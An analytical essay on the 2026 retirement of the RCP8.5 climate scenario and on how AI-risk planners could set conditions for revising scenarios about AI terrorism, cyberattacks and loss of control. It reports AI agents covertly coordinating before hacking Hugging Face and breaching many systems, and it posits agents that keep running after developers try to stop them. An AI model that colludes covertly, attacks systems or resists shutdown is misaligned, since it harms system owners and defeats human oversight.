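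Scientists also have good reasons to study extreme cases. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who set out the new scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, want a high-emissions case to study tipping points and find out how far known ways of adapting would still work. The world could also become very hot with lower emissions than RCP8.5 assumed, because the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. A study of how crops would fare at 4.5°C therefore remains useful even if its emissions path is no longer useful. These reasons justify research on severe warming, but they don't justify using RCP8.5 as the expected future.

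### Choosing the scenarios of 2026

The new set belongs to the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), which coordinates the world's climate models. Work began in June 2023 at a workshop in Reading, England, with about 40 scientists in person and another 40 online. A steering committee of 20, formed after an open call, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people late that year. In May 2024 the committee invited comments from any scientist or user, and the journal held another public review before publishing the paper in April 2026.

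The committee published its principles along with the scenarios. Each scenario had to be internally consistent and run to 2100, with simpler extensions beyond. Together, the scenarios had to cover a wide but plausible range of emissions, and most had to let the models calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Running a climate model takes a lot of computing time, so the committee settled on seven scenarios. The table compares three of them with the old worst case, using Hausfather's figures.

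| Scenario | Main assumption | CO₂ in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (2017) | No climate policy, heavy use of fossil fuels | 126 | 4.7°C |
| High (2026) | Governments roll back current policies | 55 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (2026) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C |
| Very Low (2026) | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible | −6 | 1.6°C |

The warming figures are middle estimates. For the High scenario, the 5–95% range is 2.6°C to 4.4°C. The top scenarios in the three previous generations all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming, so this is the first time the top of the scenario range has come down.

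Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. They also judge plausibility as if climate change did no damage. This matters most for the High scenario, because severe damage might reduce the economic growth that produces the emissions. They assume no damage partly because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate it, and would otherwise count it twice.

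The committee declined to give probabilities, explaining that the available methods depend on choices that many of their colleagues don't share. They do expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, since they asked for emissions "as high as plausible" and "as low as plausible". Declining is defensible, but "non-negligible" is still an unquantified probability threshold. One reviewer might have had 1 in 20 in mind and another 1 in 1,000, and neither would have noticed the disagreement. The committee could have stated a rough minimum probability without estimating how likely each scenario was.

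All of the new scenarios start from current climate policies, which governments then keep, strengthen or weaken. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium is not the most likely outcome, which should prevent the old confusion. But because no scenario describes a world without climate policy, it is harder to use the set to show what existing policies have achieved. The committee also at least partly addressed the criticism about coal. In High, the world burns considerably more fossil fuel than companies could profitably extract today, but considerably less than geologists think exists.

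The lowest scenario also changed. Emissions did not fall after 2020 as the old version assumed, so even the Very Low scenario now reaches about 1.8°C of warming around mid-century before falling back towards 1.5°C.

### The political reaction

On 17 May 2026 President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" on Truth Social and claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But the paper came from the scientists who design the modelling experiments, not from the IPCC, and RCP8.5 was never a projection of what would happen. Trump also ignored the change at the lower end of the range, which was bad news.

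Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster replied in a blog post, which Eos quotes, that RCP8.5 was "never a likely outcome", even in a world that did nothing about climate change. They added that falling clean energy costs had lowered expected emissions. Both statements are right. Scientists were right to drop the scenario now that expected emissions have fallen, but because it was never likely, they should have stopped others from using it as a forecast long ago.

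Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, and Hausfather thinks real progress accounts for around 0.7°C of that. He attributes the other 1.0°C, nearly 60% of the gap, to SSP5-8.5 never having been a particularly likely baseline. This is one expert's rough estimate, and he has criticised misuse of the scenario for years, but it doesn't flatter his own profession. It also implies that a politician who credited climate policy with the whole 1.7°C would be exaggerating.

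The retirement of RCP8.5 gave Trump an argument for a climate policy he had already adopted. He had ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement in January 2025. He had used a similar argument in May 2025, when his executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* criticised federal agencies for relying on RCP8.5 and cited scientists' own warnings against presenting it as likely.

### What the delay cost

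Climate modellers replace their scenarios every six to seven years, because each set takes years to write and more years to run. They finalised the previous set between 2015 and 2017 using data that ended in 2015. By the time the IPCC began publishing its report in 2021, several of the years the scenarios projected had already passed. A researcher who began a study in 2021 might have known about the criticism of SSP5-8.5 and still used it, because its model results were the ones available.

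The delay probably did more damage to trust than to climate science. Much of the research on extreme warming is still usable, but opponents of climate policy could point to years of studies that had called an unlikely future "business as usual". But retiring the scenario in 2020 would have left modellers without an extreme case until they had a replacement, and would have made new studies harder to compare with old ones. They could have avoided most of the harm by keeping the scenario and putting a prominent warning on the data that the scenario was not a forecast.

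RCP8.5 also had no stated condition for retirement. Suppose its makers had written in 2011 that they would withdraw it if the world's coal use stopped growing for several years. Scientists could then have presented the withdrawal as a planned step, and Trump would have found it harder to call that an admission of error. Scientists would also have had a reason to withdraw it before the next set of scenarios was due.

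### Does any AI scenario have a condition for revision?

No government or company appears to have published a condition under which it would rewrite or drop one of the three headline scenarios for AI. The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks come closest, but companies use them only to decide when to take a danger more seriously. The British government sensibly replaced its 2030 AI scenarios after less than three years, but it doesn't seem to have said beforehand what would lead it to replace them.

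In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND propose that governments set such conditions for their assumptions about timing and tie each one to something people can observe. For example, they say planners should revise scenarios in which very powerful AI arrives late if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

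The first of these is fairly easy to check. The second depends on information that AI companies hold and, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, may be reluctant to share. Both examples cover only evidence that should make a planner expect powerful AI sooner, not evidence that should make the planner expect it later. A government that used only conditions like these could make its scenarios more alarming but never less so. RCP8.5 would have needed a condition for moving to a less alarming scenario.

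Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. The climate modellers' cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow. But AI planners can rewrite a narrative in weeks, because they don't have to run it on a supercomputer first.

### Nine predictions about the first attack

The best model for writing down when to revise or retire a scenario is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In it, Stephen Casper and three colleagues try to explain a disaster before it happens. They describe how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could lead to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and end with two example scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

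Casper explained part of their reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* They count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds they took from AI laws. Casper expects the harm to come from a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and the attackers to use either an open model or a poorly safeguarded closed model (one that people can use only through its developer).

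The expected route is a useful prediction because it could easily be wrong. If the first major attack were a bombing with ordinary explosives, planned with AI's help, officials would have reason to question whether the headline scenarios cover the right weapons. The prediction about models rules out much less. Only an attack using a closed model with good safeguards would contradict it, and after an attack almost everybody would say the safeguards had been poor. The prediction would be stronger if it named a test in advance, such as whether outside experts had got past the safeguards before the model's release.

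A larger limitation is that predictions about how the first attack will happen cannot be proved wrong until one occurs. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts instead that the effect of AI on terrorism will probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses. If that is right, there may never be a major attack against which to test the nine predictions, and officials could go on preparing for one indefinitely.

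Waiting for an attack that doesn't come is also a slow way to learn. Suppose one analyst thinks the chance of a major attack is 5% a year and another thinks it is 1%. The chance of five years without an attack is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 for the first analyst

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 for the second

Someone who at first found the two analysts equally credible would favour the second by only about 55 to 45 after five quiet years. Planners therefore need conditions based on earlier signs, such as laboratory trials and smaller incidents. The table gives invented examples of such conditions for the three headline scenarios.

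| Scenario | Take it more seriously if | Take it less seriously if |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic by a lone amateur | A large laboratory trial finds that novices with AI succeed at least twice as often | Such a trial, using current models without safeguards, finds almost no difference |
| Cyberattack | Attackers usually exploit newly found flaws before owners repair them | Owners usually repair them first, for a full year |
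| Loss of control | An AI agent keeps running on outside computers after its developer tries to stop it | Developers stop every escaped agent within minutes, for two years of compulsory reporting |

Taking a scenario less seriously should rarely mean dropping it altogether. A laboratory trial that found AI made no difference would weaken the scenario about an amateur but would be little evidence about a trained group. The result could also be out of date within months as new models are released, so each condition for downgrading a scenario needs a review date.

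Expert forecasts could serve as another early sign. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, with and without AI as the direct cause. They also estimated smaller harms and losses from cybercrime. Climate modellers declined to give such probabilities. Repeated surveys show when opinion is moving, so a government could promise to review a scenario whenever the median estimate doubled or halved. It shouldn't revise a scenario on this evidence alone, because forecasters may be reacting to the same headlines as everyone else.

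Whoever writes a condition also has to decide exactly what would meet it. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted an AI-related security incident so severe that NATO or the United Nations would meet urgently in response. Its section on what would fulfill the prediction notes that the Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI in September 2025. The prediction is clearer than most warnings, but it measures how institutions react, and the Security Council might fail to meet after a serious attack because its members disagreed about whom to blame.

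### How cyberattacks rose up the agenda in 2026

The cyberattack scenario changed more in 2026 than any other headline scenario. Ministers had left it out of their statement in Seoul two years earlier. In January, experts in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that AI systems were still unreliable over long tasks. They worried that systems working independently for even short periods could speed up attacks, and that AI companies weren't protecting their models well enough against theft.

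On 2 June, a US executive order made hacking ability the test for which AI models need special attention. It directed agencies to develop a classified measure of models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. President Biden's 2023 order had listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of danger. The new definition was based only on cyberattacks, although the government's testing agreements with AI companies still covered biology and chemistry.

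The classified threshold is arguably a written condition, but it is for categorizing models, not revising a scenario, and outsiders can't check it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish its wider framework for evaluating models either. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could learn something from a detailed test, but the government could still publish how often it reviews the threshold and who can change it.

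A real incident followed in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Hiscott and colleagues report that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. More than 100 signatories of an open letter warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Pazzanese writes that by October, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems.

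So many serious software flaws came to light in October that some security experts called it "Black October". *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the wave to AI that both discovers flaws and helps hackers exploit them. One of the flaws, in the widely used web language PHP, was about ten years old. *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026) quotes a security expert who wants companies to face criminal charges when their AI hacks someone.

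The events also led Lambert (2026) to question his own opinion in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, where he writes that October was when the cyber risks of AI models "started to materialize". He is fairly calm about the response, though, and thinks overworked security teams may be a sign of "the system working". A condition based on whether owners repair flaws before attackers use them would help settle this better than a count of flaws discovered, which rises both when attackers are winning and when defenders are searching harder.

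The incidents of July to October can't have caused the June order. More capable models probably led to both, since the order followed the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 that spring. The incidents may explain why cyberattacks stayed high on the agenda afterwards.

Some critics think that such stories do harm by lasting too long. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories of technological doom helped to distract the United States from Islamic extremist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI. To support his claim about the 1990s, he would need evidence that agencies would otherwise have assigned more people to al-Qaeda. The history also supports keeping retired scenarios on file. American officials were warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in the 1990s, and a government that had permanently abandoned the idea because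 nothing happened would have been badly prepared for 2026. Officials who retire a scenario should write down what would make them reopen it.

In the usual cyberattack scenario, AI finds mistakes in software and defenders race to repair them. AI could also find a weakness in the mathematics of the encryption that protects the internet. This would be harder to fix because the software might be working as designed. Owners would have to replace the encryption method in every product that used it, which could take years for a hospital with old equipment from a dozen suppliers. An attacker who had already copied encrypted files might be able to read them later. A condition for reopening the scenario that only compared how fast people repair and exploit software flaws would not cover this case. Planners should therefore also reopen a scenario when the remedy it assumes stops working.
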